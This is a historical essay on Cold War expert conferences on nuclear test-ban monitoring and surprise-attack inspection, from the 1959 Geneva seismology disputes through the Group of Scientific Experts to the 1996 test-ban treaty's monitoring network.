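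In *Memorandum From Killian to Eisenhower*, Killian advised the president that spring that nobody could firmly estimate how well the system would detect underground tests without further testing. He did not think this ruled out every agreement. He wrote that no monitoring system would be perfect, and that the most one could do might be to make cheating very costly and uncertain. He suggested settling for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, which would need a simpler control system and few or no inspection teams, and extending it underground when detection improved. Eisenhower proposed a ban along these lines on 13 April, and Khrushchev rejected it.

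### Technical Working Group 2

In November 1959 the Soviet Union finally agreed to let experts discuss the new data. Technical Working Group 2 met in Geneva from 25 November to 18 December. Fisk again led the Americans, Fedorov led the Soviet scientists, and Penney led a small British team.

Officials in Washington wanted the meeting for opposite reasons. Opponents of a complete ban expected the scientists to disagree, which would justify a narrower treaty or an end to the talks. Supporters hoped the scientists would find a technical solution. Jacobson and Stein argue that both groups could also use the meeting to put off deciding how much risk the United States would accept. The Soviet scientists seem to have been unable to sign anything that made detection look harder than it had in 1958.

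The two sides first disagreed about the seismograph. The Americans had recorded Hardtack II with the Benioff, which they considered the best available for the fast vibrations from an explosion. The Soviet delegation argued that it distorted the signal and did not meet the 1958 specifications, so its records could not be used to judge the Geneva system. In the second week the delegates discovered that the English and Russian texts of the 1958 report described the instrument differently. The Americans built a seismograph to the Soviet reading and set it up in Oklahoma beside one like those used for Hardtack II. When a small earthquake occurred within eight hours, the new instrument recorded the first movement much less clearly than the other, but the Soviet scientists did not change their position.

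Bethe and Latter presented the decoupling theory together. Bethe wanted a test ban, and he later wrote that he had been "deeply embarrassed" to suggest that the Soviet Union would cheat on such a scale. One Soviet scientist replied that a big cavity would have almost no effect on the signal, and another said that the cavity might even strengthen the signal. Barth writes that the Soviet side kept rejecting the theory as speculation, but Jacobson and Stein report that the Soviet side accepted the calculations after informal meetings while maintaining that nobody had shown the method would work in practice. British experiments with small TNT charges supported the theory, but nobody had yet tested it with a nuclear explosion.

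The delegates also disagreed about which measurements to count. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko wanted to leave out two Californian stations with unusually low readings, and every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion. He wanted to exclude the distant stations because a layer deep in the Earth bends seismic waves so that they arrive weakly in a "shadow zone" at roughly those distances, which lowers the average. Romney replied that there was no seismological reason to discard valid data, and the American mathematician John Tukey said that other statisticians would find the Soviet procedure very peculiar. For Blanca, the Soviet selection gave a magnitude of 5.1 and the American one 4.8.

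### From two formulas to 22,000 earthquakes

From such measurements each side drew a formula for the magnitude M that an underground explosion of Y kilotons would produce:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

At one kiloton, where the logarithm of the yield is 0, the American formula gives 3.65 and the Soviet one gives 4.2. At five kilotons, where the logarithm is about 0.70, they give about 4.35 and 4.67.

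| Explosion | American magnitude | Soviet magnitude | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 0.55 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 0.32 |

The two formulas agree at about 45 kilotons, so they differed most for the small explosions that the negotiators were worried about.

Seismologists gauge how hard it is to monitor for explosions of a given magnitude by counting the earthquakes that are at least as strong. In 1958 the experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now raised the number to 25,000. The Soviet scientists lowered it to 7,400 and then, in their final report, to 3,000. A network that identified nine in ten of these earthquakes would leave 2,500 unexplained events a year by the American estimate and 300 by the final Soviet one.

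The formulas account for only part of this gap. As a rule of thumb, earthquakes become ten times as common with each whole step down in magnitude. A difference of 0.55 therefore multiplies the count by about 3.5, which is close to the ratio between 25,000 and 7,400. To reach 3,000, the Soviet scientists presumably also changed how they counted earthquakes or measured their strength. This was possible because seismologists used three magnitude scales that gave slightly different values. Each side accused the other of misusing them.

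The number of earthquakes was very uncertain. Wolfgang Panofsky, an American physicist in the working group, told Congress in April 1960 that good records of small earthquakes existed only for California and New Zealand. Estimates for the Soviet Union were extrapolations, and he thought their uncertainty was larger than the whole change caused by Hardtack II. Many of the American scientists concluded that the number of inspections was essentially a political question, as the Soviet side had maintained.

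The working group agreed on some improvements to instruments and methods but on little else, and each delegation attached its own report. Barth observes that every scientist's position matched his nationality. The records support this for the Americans and Russians, but the British, who sided with the Americans on most points, disagreed with them on magnitude and the number of earthquakes. Bethe made the case for decoupling although it damaged the treaty he favoured, so the American scientists were not simply arguing for what they wanted politically. Barth also found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. With so few measurements, scientists on both sides could defend the interpretation that suited their government without being dishonest.

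### From formulas to quotas

The diplomats then tried to reach a deal despite the disagreement. On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75 and leave out smaller ones until monitoring improved. It also accepted a limit on inspections of about twenty a year in the Soviet Union. On 19 March the Soviet Union agreed to the threshold, provided that everyone also temporarily stopped smaller tests. It did not specify a number of inspections.

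Defining the threshold by seismic magnitude avoided the question of how many kilotons it represented. American experts took magnitude 4.75 to mean about 20 kilotons, but the formula they had defended in December gives about 13, and the Soviet formula gives about seven.

By March 1961 the United States was asking for twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union was offering three. The Soviet government resumed testing that September, and the Geneva conference ended without a treaty in January 1962.

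American research made monitoring look easier in some ways and harder in others. Seismologists cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. Gnome, a three-kiloton explosion in New Mexico salt, produced a stronger signal than the five-kiloton Logan explosion. But seismologists estimated Gnome's depth at about 130 kilometres, when it was actually about 350 metres. Under the rules the Soviet Union proposed in 1960, they would have classed it as an earthquake, and nobody could have inspected the site.

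After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy asked for eight to ten inspections a year and Khrushchev offered two to three. The two governments also discussed sealed automatic seismic stations on Soviet territory. The Americans thought seven stations might be enough, and the Soviets would accept three. The talks ended on 31 January 1963 without agreement on the number of inspections or stations.

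American data suggested that 10 to 15 events above magnitude 4.75 would remain unidentified in the Soviet Union each year. Suppose there were twelve, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose which sites to visit at random. A quota of three visits would have given them a 25 per cent chance of reaching the test site, and a quota of eight a 67 per cent chance. Governments still had to judge whether a 25 per cent chance was enough to deter cheating, and whether five more visits were worth the risk of spying.

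The figures also overstate how well inspection would work, because they are based on the assumption that a visit always exposes a test. Studies during Hardtack II had found that inspectors would have a fairly small chance of recovering radioactive debris from an underground explosion. The American delegation mentioned this at Geneva but chose not to stress it.

### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and no longer insisted on also halting underground tests. Kennedy sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow to try for a complete ban and settle for a partial one if necessary. The Americans brought one seismologist, Frank Press, and asked for him to meet Soviet colleagues, but were told that all of them were unavailable. The negotiators dropped the complete ban within days, initialled the partial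 treaty on 25 July and signed it on 5 August.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty provides for no inspectors, control posts or international organisation, and each side relied on its national technical means. The parties banned the tests they thought they could detect from outside, though they had some doubts about space, and left out the tests that had caused the dispute. This was close to what Killian had suggested in 1959.

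The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the United States kept up an extensive programme of underground tests. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 tests underground.

### What seismologists learned later

Those tests supplied the data the experts had lacked. In 1996, Richards and Zavales found that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the level the United States wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network.

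Both sides had argued in 1958 and 1959 about identifying explosions by the direction of the first seismic movement, but this method turned out to be very unreliable because noise often hides that direction. Seismologists succeeded in telling explosions from earthquakes by comparing two kinds of waves. Both events send waves through the body of the Earth, but explosions produce much weaker surface waves. James Brune and colleagues reported in 1963 that most earthquakes in their sample produced surface waves five to ten times as large as the strongest from explosions of comparable size. The discovery came too late to affect the negotiations.

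Romney's January 1959 estimate implied that at least 100 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s that number was about zero. Richards and Zavales also calculate that the network of 170 posts would have worked down to about magnitude 3. American officials had wanted magnitude 4, which corresponds to signals ten times as strong.

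Neither side's formula was right. Later measurements in Nevada give a magnitude of 3.92 for a one-kiloton test, almost exactly halfway between the American and Soviet figures. At the main Soviet test site, where harder rock and different geology let more of the signal through, the same test would measure 4.45, higher than even the Soviet scientists had claimed. Seismologists now count about 7,500 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more. By the same rule of thumb as before, roughly 9,000 earthquakes a year are at least as large as a one-kiloton test in Nevada, and 2,700 are at least as large as one at the Soviet site. The 1958 estimate of 10,000 was quite good for Nevada. The Soviet figure of 3,000 was about right for the Soviet Union, but partly by luck, since no one had yet exploded a nuclear bomb underground there.

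Decoupling has proved much harder to carry out than its inventors expected. In 1962, an American project planned to dig a cavity for an explosion of only 100 tons, at a cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not started on the cavity.

### Would better science in 1958 have changed the result?

There is a good case that better seismology would have helped secure a complete test ban. Eisenhower, Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev all appear to have favoured one, and inspections were among the main obstacles. If the experts had known how to compare surface waves with body waves, the monitoring system would have left few unexplained events for inspectors to visit. The United States would also not have had to revise an agreed finding two months into the negotiations. The conference adopted four treaty articles in its first 28 meetings but none in the next 43, after Wadsworth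 presented the new data, although the delegates were also arguing about voting and staff. In 1963 senators who doubted a complete ban could cite official estimates that were too pessimistic.

The opposing case starts with people who opposed a complete ban whatever seismologists found. The Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission had opposed a separate test ban before Hardtack II, and the Joint Chiefs made continued underground testing a condition of their support for a partial ban. Teller had commissioned the search for methods of evasion because he distrusted the Soviet Union and wanted to keep testing. Better data on ordinary explosions would not have answered Latter's theory about cavities. Powerful Soviet groups resisted admitting almost any number of foreign inspectors. Jacobson and Stein conclude that the American and Soviet leaders would probably have gone further than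 many of their officials, and that a complete ban needed wider support than either had.

Later events favour this second view. If poor seismology had been the main obstacle, governments should have agreed on a complete ban soon after the late 1960s, but they did not agree on a text until 1996. This evidence is imperfect because both countries had large underground programmes to protect by the late 1960s, and a chance that existed in 1960 may have passed. Still, a better way of recognising earthquakes seems unlikely to have overcome the military's wish to keep testing.

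The experts also probably could not have had much better science in 1958, because they needed records of many underground explosions, and getting them meant carrying out the tests that the treaty was supposed to stop. They could still have given their governments a wider range for the number of unexplained events and a procedure for revising it. In March 1959 the negotiators agreed that the treaty organisation would review the control system two years after the treaty took effect, but they had no such procedure for the negotiations themselves, so the Soviet Union could treat the American correction as an attempt to back out.

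## The 1958 Surprise Attack Conference

On 10 November 1958, ten days after the test-ban negotiations opened in Geneva, another group of experts met there to discuss how to guard against surprise attack. They came from five Western countries (the United States, Britain, France, Canada and Italy) and five Eastern ones (the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Albania). The conference ended on 18 December, and the two sides never agreed on an agenda. The Conference of Experts on a test ban had produced a joint report that summer, although governments had not committed themselves to a limit in either case.

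### Two versions of the subject

The Soviet government had proposed the talks and wanted them to produce recommendations that combined observation of attack preparations with steps towards disarmament. In a note of 10 November, which TASS published as *USSR Note on Surprise Attack Conference* (1958), it called any study of surprise attack without such steps useless. American officials wanted a technical study of how inspectors, aircraft and instruments could observe preparations for an attack.

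Most of the Soviet proposals concerned Europe. As in 1955, the Soviet Union offered control posts at ports and railway junctions, provided that states also took definite disarmament measures. Joint aerial photography would cover the territory up to 800 kilometres on each side of the line between NATO and Warsaw Treaty forces. A second zone would cover part of the Soviet Far East and a corresponding part of the United States. Moscow radio said on the opening day that flights over the whole of both countries, as the West proposed, would have to wait for the final stage of disarmament.

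### The American study of August 1958

The United States had prepared for the talks with a study by seven officials and scientists, under the chemist George Kistiakowsky. The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958), which included General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force and Richard Bissell of the CIA, reported on 15 August. It relied partly on a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee that had examined large bomber and ballistic missile attacks and, more briefly, local conventional attacks. The panel did not have time to study naval forces, controls on nuclear warheads, or the complications that allies and China would create.

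The panel concluded that observation and reporting alone gave "very inadequate protection" against a massive attack, particularly by missiles. Inspectors might see some signs that bombers were about to attack or that a country was preparing for general war. They would be more useful against local attacks and in preventing accidental war. If a missile exploded by accident, for example, a government that could see the other side's forces standing idle would be less likely to strike back at once.

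The panel found that even a little observation would have some value, but that unlimited inspection would still not be decisive. It therefore compared several kinds of agreement that would also restrict the forces themselves:

| Type of agreement | The panel's assessment |
|---|---|
| Observation and reporting only | Very inadequate against a massive attack |
| Limits on bomber operations | Clearer signs of an attack, but a greater loss of efficiency for the American air force than for the Soviet one |
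| Rules to lengthen the time missiles need before firing | Extremely complex to monitor, and advantageous to a government that broke them |
| Limits on the number of missiles | More promising, because an attack would achieve less, but only with unrestricted inspection from the ground and air |
| Elimination of missiles | Possibly safer still, if monitoring worked and enough bombers remained for retaliation |

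The working group concluded that an agreement should aim more to make a massive attack unrewarding than to give longer warning of it. It thought the coming talks were unlikely to deal effectively with the threat if the experts discussed only inspection. But the United States had not decided which limits on its own forces it would accept. The group called for more study before the talks, so that American experts could discuss the threat "against the background of clear policy".

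Officials also had to decide how much inspectors could see. The panel had assumed free access to all locations, but the working group noted that both sides might want to close some places to inspectors, such as code rooms. Any closed area would protect secrets but could also be used to hide weapons.

### Instructions without limits

Washington did not settle the matter in time. *Memorandum From Minshull to Killian* (Minshull, 1958), written on 23 September by an official in Killian's office, describes the dispute. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the delegation to discuss only inspection. The State Department wanted it to consider limits on forces as well, because it thought the talks would otherwise be useless.

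Minshull also reported that military officers were privately arguing that limits on bombers and long-range missiles would leave the United States weaker than the Soviet Union, because the United States relied on great strength in a few types of weapon. When others replied that the talks were only technical, the officers answered that they had heard the same about the test-ban experts. They believed that the technical success of the first conference, together with world opinion and Soviet propaganda, had forced the country to stop testing without an inspection system in place. The outcome of that conference therefore made the military less willing to let experts explore freely at the second.

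Senior officials were still arguing on 16 October over whether the American delegation could discuss limits, according to the *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, warned that any talk of limits would let the Soviet delegates bring up old proposals such as banning the bomb. William Foster, who was to lead the delegation, suggested assessing hypothetical limits in general terms, as percentages or as "minimum cuts" and "substantial cuts". Killian supported giving the delegates some freedom, and said that every technical analysis he had seen found little value in more observation of missiles. Quarles was willing to let the delegation study limits while preparing, but wanted it to consult Washington before discussing them in Geneva. The State Department agreed to redraft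 the instructions, and in the end the American experts went to Geneva without authority to discuss limits or disarmament.

### Five weeks in Geneva

The opening speeches confirmed the disagreement. Vasily Kuznetsov, a first deputy foreign minister, led the Soviet delegation, and three of his four colleagues were generals. Kuznetsov said that experts could work out reliable safeguards only if states completely banned nuclear weapons, closed their foreign bases and reduced their conventional forces. According to Moscow radio, Foster did not mention disarmament and insisted on speaking of "reducing" the danger of surprise attack, while the Soviet side spoke of "preventing" it.

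The Western delegations submitted technical papers, but their missile experts apparently never held a working session with the Soviet side. On 15 December the American missile group sent its comments to Jerome Wiesner, a member of the delegation, and the CIA kept a copy in its file *Participation in Geneva Surprise Attack Discussions* (1959). The group remarked that such sessions would probably have required a good calculator, graph paper and tables of logarithms, which were hard to find in Geneva. The missile experts of the five Western countries first met as a group on 25 November, two weeks after the conference opened. The Americans could not share secret information with all their allies, so they took many technical details from *Aviation Week*, a trade magazine.

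The group's technical comments were more serious. Inspectors at a missile site can give useful warning only if their message arrives before the missile, and an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target. The American experts had argued throughout about whether a fast and reliable communication system was feasible. They recommended extensive practical trials before anyone claimed that missile warning was "technically feasible". They also wanted to test aerial search against real missile sites, because they disagreed about how far to trust it. They did not know whether Soviet missiles would be fixed or mobile, so it was hard to design inspections that would cover both. They thought that nobody had sufficiently studied the political acceptability or economic effects of many of the proposals.

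Kistiakowsky also privately grew more worried about inspection while the delegation submitted papers asserting its value. He told Eisenhower this after the conference, according to the *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* in Foreign Relations of the United States. He feared that Soviet inspectors would learn where American forces were, how ready they were and how well they were protected. If the system then failed to warn of an attack, it would have given the Soviet Union a great advantage. He also reported that the experts saw no way to monitor submarines carrying missiles.

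The conference adjourned on 18 December without a date for resuming. According to *Conference at Geneva* (1958), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, Kuznetsov told reporters that the West had turned the conference "into a means of preparing a surprise attack" by seeking control posts that could collect military information. The East had proposed to meet again on 5 January, but the West would not set a date until diplomats had agreed on what the experts should discuss.

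### What inspectors would have had to detect

A test ban prohibits nuclear explosions, so everyone knew what its monitors and inspectors would be looking for. The experts that summer could estimate how many posts were needed for any size of explosion they chose. At the meeting of 16 October, John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, could also give figures for inspections. He understood that a system needing 100 inspections for a threshold of five kilotons would need 1,800 for one kiloton. The numbers were uncertain.

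Nobody could make the same calculation for surprise attack. A warning system has to detect preparations for an attack, but neither side had proposed a rule saying which preparations were forbidden. Air forces send up bombers for exercises, missile crews practise launches, and armies move troops by train. Inspectors might observe all of this perfectly and still not know whether an attack was coming. The working group expected signs of a government's intentions to become more ambiguous as missiles replaced bombers. Without a defined violation, the experts could not set a detection threshold or estimate the chance of catching a violator.

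A limit on forces would have solved this part of the problem. Suppose two countries agree to keep no more than 50 bombers each in the air at once. An inspector who counts 60 has found a violation, and an expert can work out how many airfields inspectors must watch to be 90 per cent sure of noticing the extra ten. Without the limit, the same 60 bombers could simply be on an exercise. Kistiakowsky told Eisenhower that the scientists and officers in his group had come to see inspection combined with arms limits as the only fruitful approach. His examples included limits on aircraft in the air, total missiles and submarines on patrol. With such limits, inspectors would have ample time to check compliance, and security would no longer depend on a warning arriving within minutes.

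Experts can study a limit before governments accept it. Melman's contributors had assumed a wish to disarm, and Foster's hypothetical cuts would have given the experts at Geneva a similar assumption to work from. The American delegation lacked permission to discuss such assumptions with the other side, partly because the military feared that discussing them would lead to a commitment.

Poor preparation added to the technical difficulties. In March 1959 Killian told Eisenhower that the government had given more thought to monitoring nuclear tests than to monitoring any other kind of arms limitation, and he criticised the "ad hoc and hurried preparation" for the surprise attack conference. More time might have settled the arguments about communications and aerial search, but governments would then have known only how quickly and clearly inspectors could report what they saw. They still would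 not have known which reports meant that an attack was coming.

### The case for blaming Soviet policy

The official American *Summary of Print Volume III* of Foreign Relations of the United States puts more weight on Soviet behaviour. It says that the conference made significant progress on technical issues but that the Soviet Union resisted inspection of its military sites. Kistiakowsky's account partly supports this view. He said that the Soviet delegates refused to discuss long-range missiles, which they treated as a special subject, although these were among the weapons that most worried the Americans. Kuznetsov's conditions, including a complete nuclear ban and the closure of foreign bases, were also far beyond what any group of experts could grant.

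Two months earlier, the CIA's *Probable Soviet Positions at a Technical Conference* (1958) had predicted that Moscow would take this position, following its general disarmament policy and seeking limits on the most threatening Western forces. At the October meeting, American officials generally agreed that the summer's report on a test ban had depended on a Soviet political decision to reach agreement. If they were right, a better agenda would not have produced a joint report on surprise attack unless the Soviet government wanted one.

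Soviet policy is probably enough to explain why the two sides signed nothing, although American instructions also excluded half of what the Soviet side had come to discuss. But Soviet policy does not explain why the technical case for observation was weak. The president's science advisers worked in Washington, with no Soviet delegates to obstruct them, and still found that observation alone would do little against a massive attack. If Kuznetsov had accepted the full Western agenda, the experts would have gone on to design a system that Kistiakowsky thought might harm American security. The historians' description of "significant progress" is also hard to reconcile with the missile group's view that basic claims about warning still needed practical trials.

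### Later use of the work

Killian called the conference "a small but important beginning" and wanted officials to study surprise attack continuously. The delegation had proposed a small pilot inspection system in the United States to test its ideas. Kistiakowsky wanted a military task force to try inspection against real forces, because all the work so far had been on paper, and Eisenhower agreed.

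The State Department proposed a new study that would include arms control measures, which started another argument about whether policy or study should come first. The Joint Chiefs objected in March 1959 in the *Memorandum From Twining to McElroy* (1959). They wanted the government to review its whole disarmament policy and then study surprise attack within that policy, because a study done first might reach conclusions that national policy could not accept. They also wanted the group to examine limits on the readiness of American forces only to argue against them. But their draft instructions corrected one fault of the Geneva talks by having the group identify specific measures first and then design a verification system for each, including its staff, equipment and cost.

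In April the President's Science Advisory Committee also pressed for better preparation, citing both Geneva conferences. Killian passed on its advice in *Letter From Killian to Herter*. A year later Kistiakowsky submitted a report, listed in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, on whether the United States could monitor an agreement to stop or limit the testing and production of ballistic missiles. Both are acts that a treaty could name.

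There is less evidence that governments used the detailed papers from Geneva. Surprise attack returned as one part of larger disarmament plans. In January 1960 the defense secretary, Thomas Gates, sent the State Department a joint study by the State and Defense Departments with his *Letter From Gates to Herter*. The study recommended immediate negotiation of a European inspection zone against surprise attack. That spring the Western countries took a staged disarmament plan to a new ten-nation conference. According to the *Official Report of the U.S. Delegation*, the plan's first two stages combined measures against surprise attack with a halt to producing nuclear material for weapons and the first reductions in conventional forces.

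## Standing expert groups without a negotiation

The two Geneva conferences of experts in 1958 lasted seven weeks and five weeks. The Group of Scientific Experts, which began meeting in Geneva in August 1976, continued for twenty years. It designed a worldwide network of seismic stations to monitor a ban on all nuclear tests, and it tested the network three times. For most of that period there was no multilateral negotiation on such a ban.

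### How the group began

After the partial test ban of 1963, diplomats kept discussing underground tests at a disarmament conference in Geneva, now the Conference on Disarmament. Seismologists occasionally joined them. In *The GSE Story*, Console (2025) describes the last of these meetings, which he attended for Italy in July 1973. Five delegations submitted seven papers, on topics from magnitude measurements to the records of a Japanese observatory. Two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded afterwards that occasional meetings would achieve nothing concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a clear government mandate and a steady work programme. Sweden proposed one, and the conference set it up on 22 July 1976.

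Seismologists already knew roughly what a good network could detect. In 1969 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute had published a study by specialists from ten countries, four of them nuclear powers. According to Console's summary, they found that explosions of ten kilotons or more were easy to detect anywhere in the world, and that those of one to ten kilotons were detectable in most regions. Smaller explosions were difficult to detect, particularly if someone muffled them in a cavity. The specialists had in mind a network of 50 to 100 high-quality stations. Nobody had yet shown that dozens of countries, some of them enemies, could run such a network together.

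### The mandate and the members

The conference asked the group to specify a monitoring system with three parts: a global network of stations, chosen from those that countries already had or planned to build; a means of sending data quickly from the stations to data centres; and the centres themselves, with their procedures and costs. The experts studied what the system could do. The conference had not asked them to judge whether it would be good enough for a treaty, and they left that decision to governments.

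Scientists from 21 member states of the conference attended at least one of the first four sessions, and six other countries, including Norway and Australia, sent experts by invitation. The United States took part from the start. Britain, the Soviet Union and most of its allies missed the first session but came to later ones. France and China, which both had nuclear weapons, stayed away at first, but a Chinese scientist had joined by 1986 and a French one by 1993.

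A government that opposed a ban could take part because attending did not commit it to anything. *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), a briefing by the London non-profit VERTIC, notes that the group's research agenda had no connection to political negotiations. Members did not have to agree on whether a ban was desirable, how many inspections a country should accept or who should judge a suspicious tremor, all of which diplomats had argued about for much of 1958 to 1963.

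Governments also wanted good seismic data for their own purposes. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, describes how the United States agreed in 1968 to pay for a large seismic array in south-eastern Norway, where the geology was favourable for recording Soviet tests. An array is a cluster of instruments whose combined signals stand out better from background noise. NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that ran it, became one of the group's main contributors. According to a review of the book published by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, a comparison made after the cold war with American and Soviet test records showed that the array had recorded every test.

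Countries could take part without committing to a test ban, so their participation was poor evidence that they would accept one. India sent scientists to the first session and Pakistan to a later one. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and neither has signed the test-ban treaty.

The group's first mandate ran only until its report in March 1978, but the conference renewed it that year and again in 1979. Ulf Ericsson of Sweden chaired the group until he died in 1982, and Dahlman succeeded him. Frode Ringdal of Norway was its scientific secretary for all twenty years. The members therefore had time to run an experiment, find its faults and try again, which nobody at the 1958 conferences could do.

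### Three technical tests

The group planned to exchange two levels of data. For Level I, an analyst at each station read the seismograms every day and noted when each wave arrived, how strong it was and how fast the ground vibrated. A national centre put these measurements into a standard bulletin and sent it by telex over the communication network of the world's weather services. An international centre could then compare arrival times from several stations and work out where and when the event had occurred. Level II consisted mainly of the recordings themselves. These were so much larger that countries would send them only on request, for events of particular interest.

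Level I bulletins were easy to send, but they contained only a national analyst's measurements. Nobody abroad could check the reading or study the shape of the signal without the recording. In 1958 Western scientists had worried that a government might falsify its own stations' records, and bulletins alone did not address that concern.

The first large test, in 1984, relied on Level I data. In August 1986, the month the group reported on the test, the Soviet Union proposed that countries exchange Level II data as well. The following year the experts proposed a system with several international data centres, which would all receive and analyse the data.

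The group tried this out in 1991. Countries sent both levels of data over faster links to four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. The traffic came to 3.1 megabytes a day, about the size of one digital photograph. Having centres in both superpowers meant that neither had to rely on the other's analysis, which was presumably part of the appeal. But four staffs had to process data from the same earthquakes and reconcile their results. For the third test, the group replaced the four centres with a single one in Arlington. The end of the cold war probably made it easier for Moscow to accept a centre on American soil.

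The third test began full operation on 1 January 1995. Ringdal's NORSAR paper *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996) reports on the first year. By then, 45 countries were supplying data from 42 primary and 85 auxiliary stations, fewer than the 58 and 93 the group had planned. Even so, the system had to process about ten times as much data as any existing seismic monitoring system.

Ringdal's paper is frank about the faults:

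- Recruiting countries had been harder and much slower than expected, and the group had depended on participants giving each other money and technical help.
- The stations were unevenly spread, so many of the conclusions came from selected regions.
- Some communication links were inadequate.
- The data centre needed more backup equipment, because the group had specified that the system should be at least 99 per cent reliable.
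- The experts had to develop better ways to prove that data were authentic.
- They wanted to locate events to within 1,000 square kilometres, which is a square about 32 kilometres on each side, but needed considerably more calibration to do so on every continent.

The group had also learned from its earlier tests to plan the evaluation before building the system. This time it gave the task to experts who knew the system well but did not operate it.

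In regions with enough stations, the results confirmed the theoretical estimates of what the network would detect and locate with 90 per cent reliability. This was much better evidence than the experts of 1958 had when they extrapolated from a single explosion. Natural earthquakes made this evidence possible because they occur every day, so seismologists can test a network without anyone exploding a bomb. By February 2000 the Arlington centre had listed 99,212 events, more than 50 a day. But earthquakes can be used to test only whether a network detects and locates tremors, not whether analysts would recognise a nuclear test that a government had deliberately muffled.

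### Discussing verification in place of a ban

While the scientists worked, diplomats made little progress. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened their own talks on a complete ban in October 1977 and suspended them indefinitely in 1980. The Geneva conference was then the only multilateral negotiating body that regularly discussed the subject, and its members disagreed about what they could do there. Some governments wanted to start negotiating at once, while others wanted a moratorium on testing or a step-by-step approach to a ban.

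*In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Schmalberger, 1991), a guide to these debates for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, calls the resulting mandates compromises. In 1982 and 1983 the conference had committees that could examine verification and compliance but not negotiate a treaty. It had no such committee again until 1990. The new committee could also discuss the structure and scope of a treaty, but by early 1991 the conference had still not negotiated a treaty.

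Schmalberger wrote that over three decades verification had come to "offer a possibility to hide a lack of political will". The nuclear powers said they needed tests to develop new weapons and to make sure the old ones worked. A government that held this view could avoid defending it in public by saying that monitoring needed more study and pointing to the Group of Scientific Experts. If Richards and Zavales are right that monitoring had met the American demands of 1963 by the end of the 1960s, the scientists spent twenty years improving methods that were already good enough.

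VERTIC defends the group by saying that it kept the idea of a complete test ban alive when governments had little or no interest in one. This is plausible, but VERTIC exaggerates when it also calls the group the only continuing multilateral dialogue on disarmament during the cold war, since the same conference worked on a treaty against chemical weapons in the 1980s. Much of the praise for the group comes from its own members, including Dahlman, Ringdal and Console, and VERTIC had research money from the Norwegian foreign ministry.

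A critic who claims that the group delayed a ban would need evidence that some government would have accepted one without the group. Schmalberger offers no such evidence and attributes the lack of progress to national security concerns and shifts in policy. He describes the conference's work on a test ban as valuable and essential. The group may have made governments a little more comfortable refusing a ban, but there is no sign that it caused them to refuse.

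### The negotiations of 1994 to 1996

The politics of a test ban changed before the scientific work was finished. On 24 October 1990 the Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. The Norwegian parliament asked what the government would do to promote a ban, and the foreign minister commissioned an expert study, which his ministry published in May 1992. In 1994 the Conference on Disarmament began negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions.

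According to Ringdal and his co-authors, the negotiators drew heavily on the group's results and its members' expertise. The group sent them a report on seismic monitoring in March 1994 and another on the third test in August 1996. The treaty's monitoring system supports this account because, like the third test, it has primary and auxiliary seismic stations, a single international data centre, and national centres that connect each country to it. By January 1996, most of the primary stations proposed for the treaty were already taking part in the test. The Arlington centre later handled data from more than 200 facilities of all kinds, and by early 2002 it had transferred its software to the treaty's own data centre in Vienna.

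The group planned 151 stations, nearly as many as the 1958 network's total of about 170 posts. This time countries would run the stations on their own territory and send the data abroad, so they would not have to admit foreign staff.

The treaty also settles who judges a suspicious event, which the experts of 1958 had left open. The data centre collects and analyses signals but leaves each government to judge, from the shared data and its own national technical means, whether anyone has broken the treaty. NORSAR does this work for Norway and gave the government detailed assessments of the Indian, Pakistani and North Korean tests. The treaty's secretariat has no mandate to provide such assessments.

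The timing of the treaty is the best answer to the charge that the group helped governments delay a ban. In May 1996 Ringdal still thought many important components of the system needed further development and evaluation. The negotiators finished the text that summer without waiting for this work, and the third test ran until February 2000. Governments that wanted a treaty could accept a monitoring system with known faults and improve it later. This also makes it hard to believe that the faults of earlier systems prevented a treaty in the 1980s, so Schmalberger's suspicion of governments looks justified even if the criticism of the scientists does not.

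The negotiators also handled bad news better than their predecessors. The American correction of January 1959 had come from one government's analysis of its own explosions. In 1995 and 1996, scientists from many countries ran the monitoring network together and reported its faults to the conference. They had designed the network's trial so that the network could change as they learned, and no delegation had to treat a new figure as an attempt to back out.

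It is harder to say how much the group's work sped up the treaty. The monitoring system has three other networks, which detect radioactive material, sound waves in the ocean, and very low-frequency sound in the air. None of them had a comparable period of international preparation, and Ringdal described seismic monitoring as the best developed of the four technologies. The negotiators included all three anyway, modelling them on the seismic network. They could probably have written a treaty without the group. But preparation mattered most in seismology, because earlier negotiations had failed over underground tests.

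### A working system for a treaty not in force

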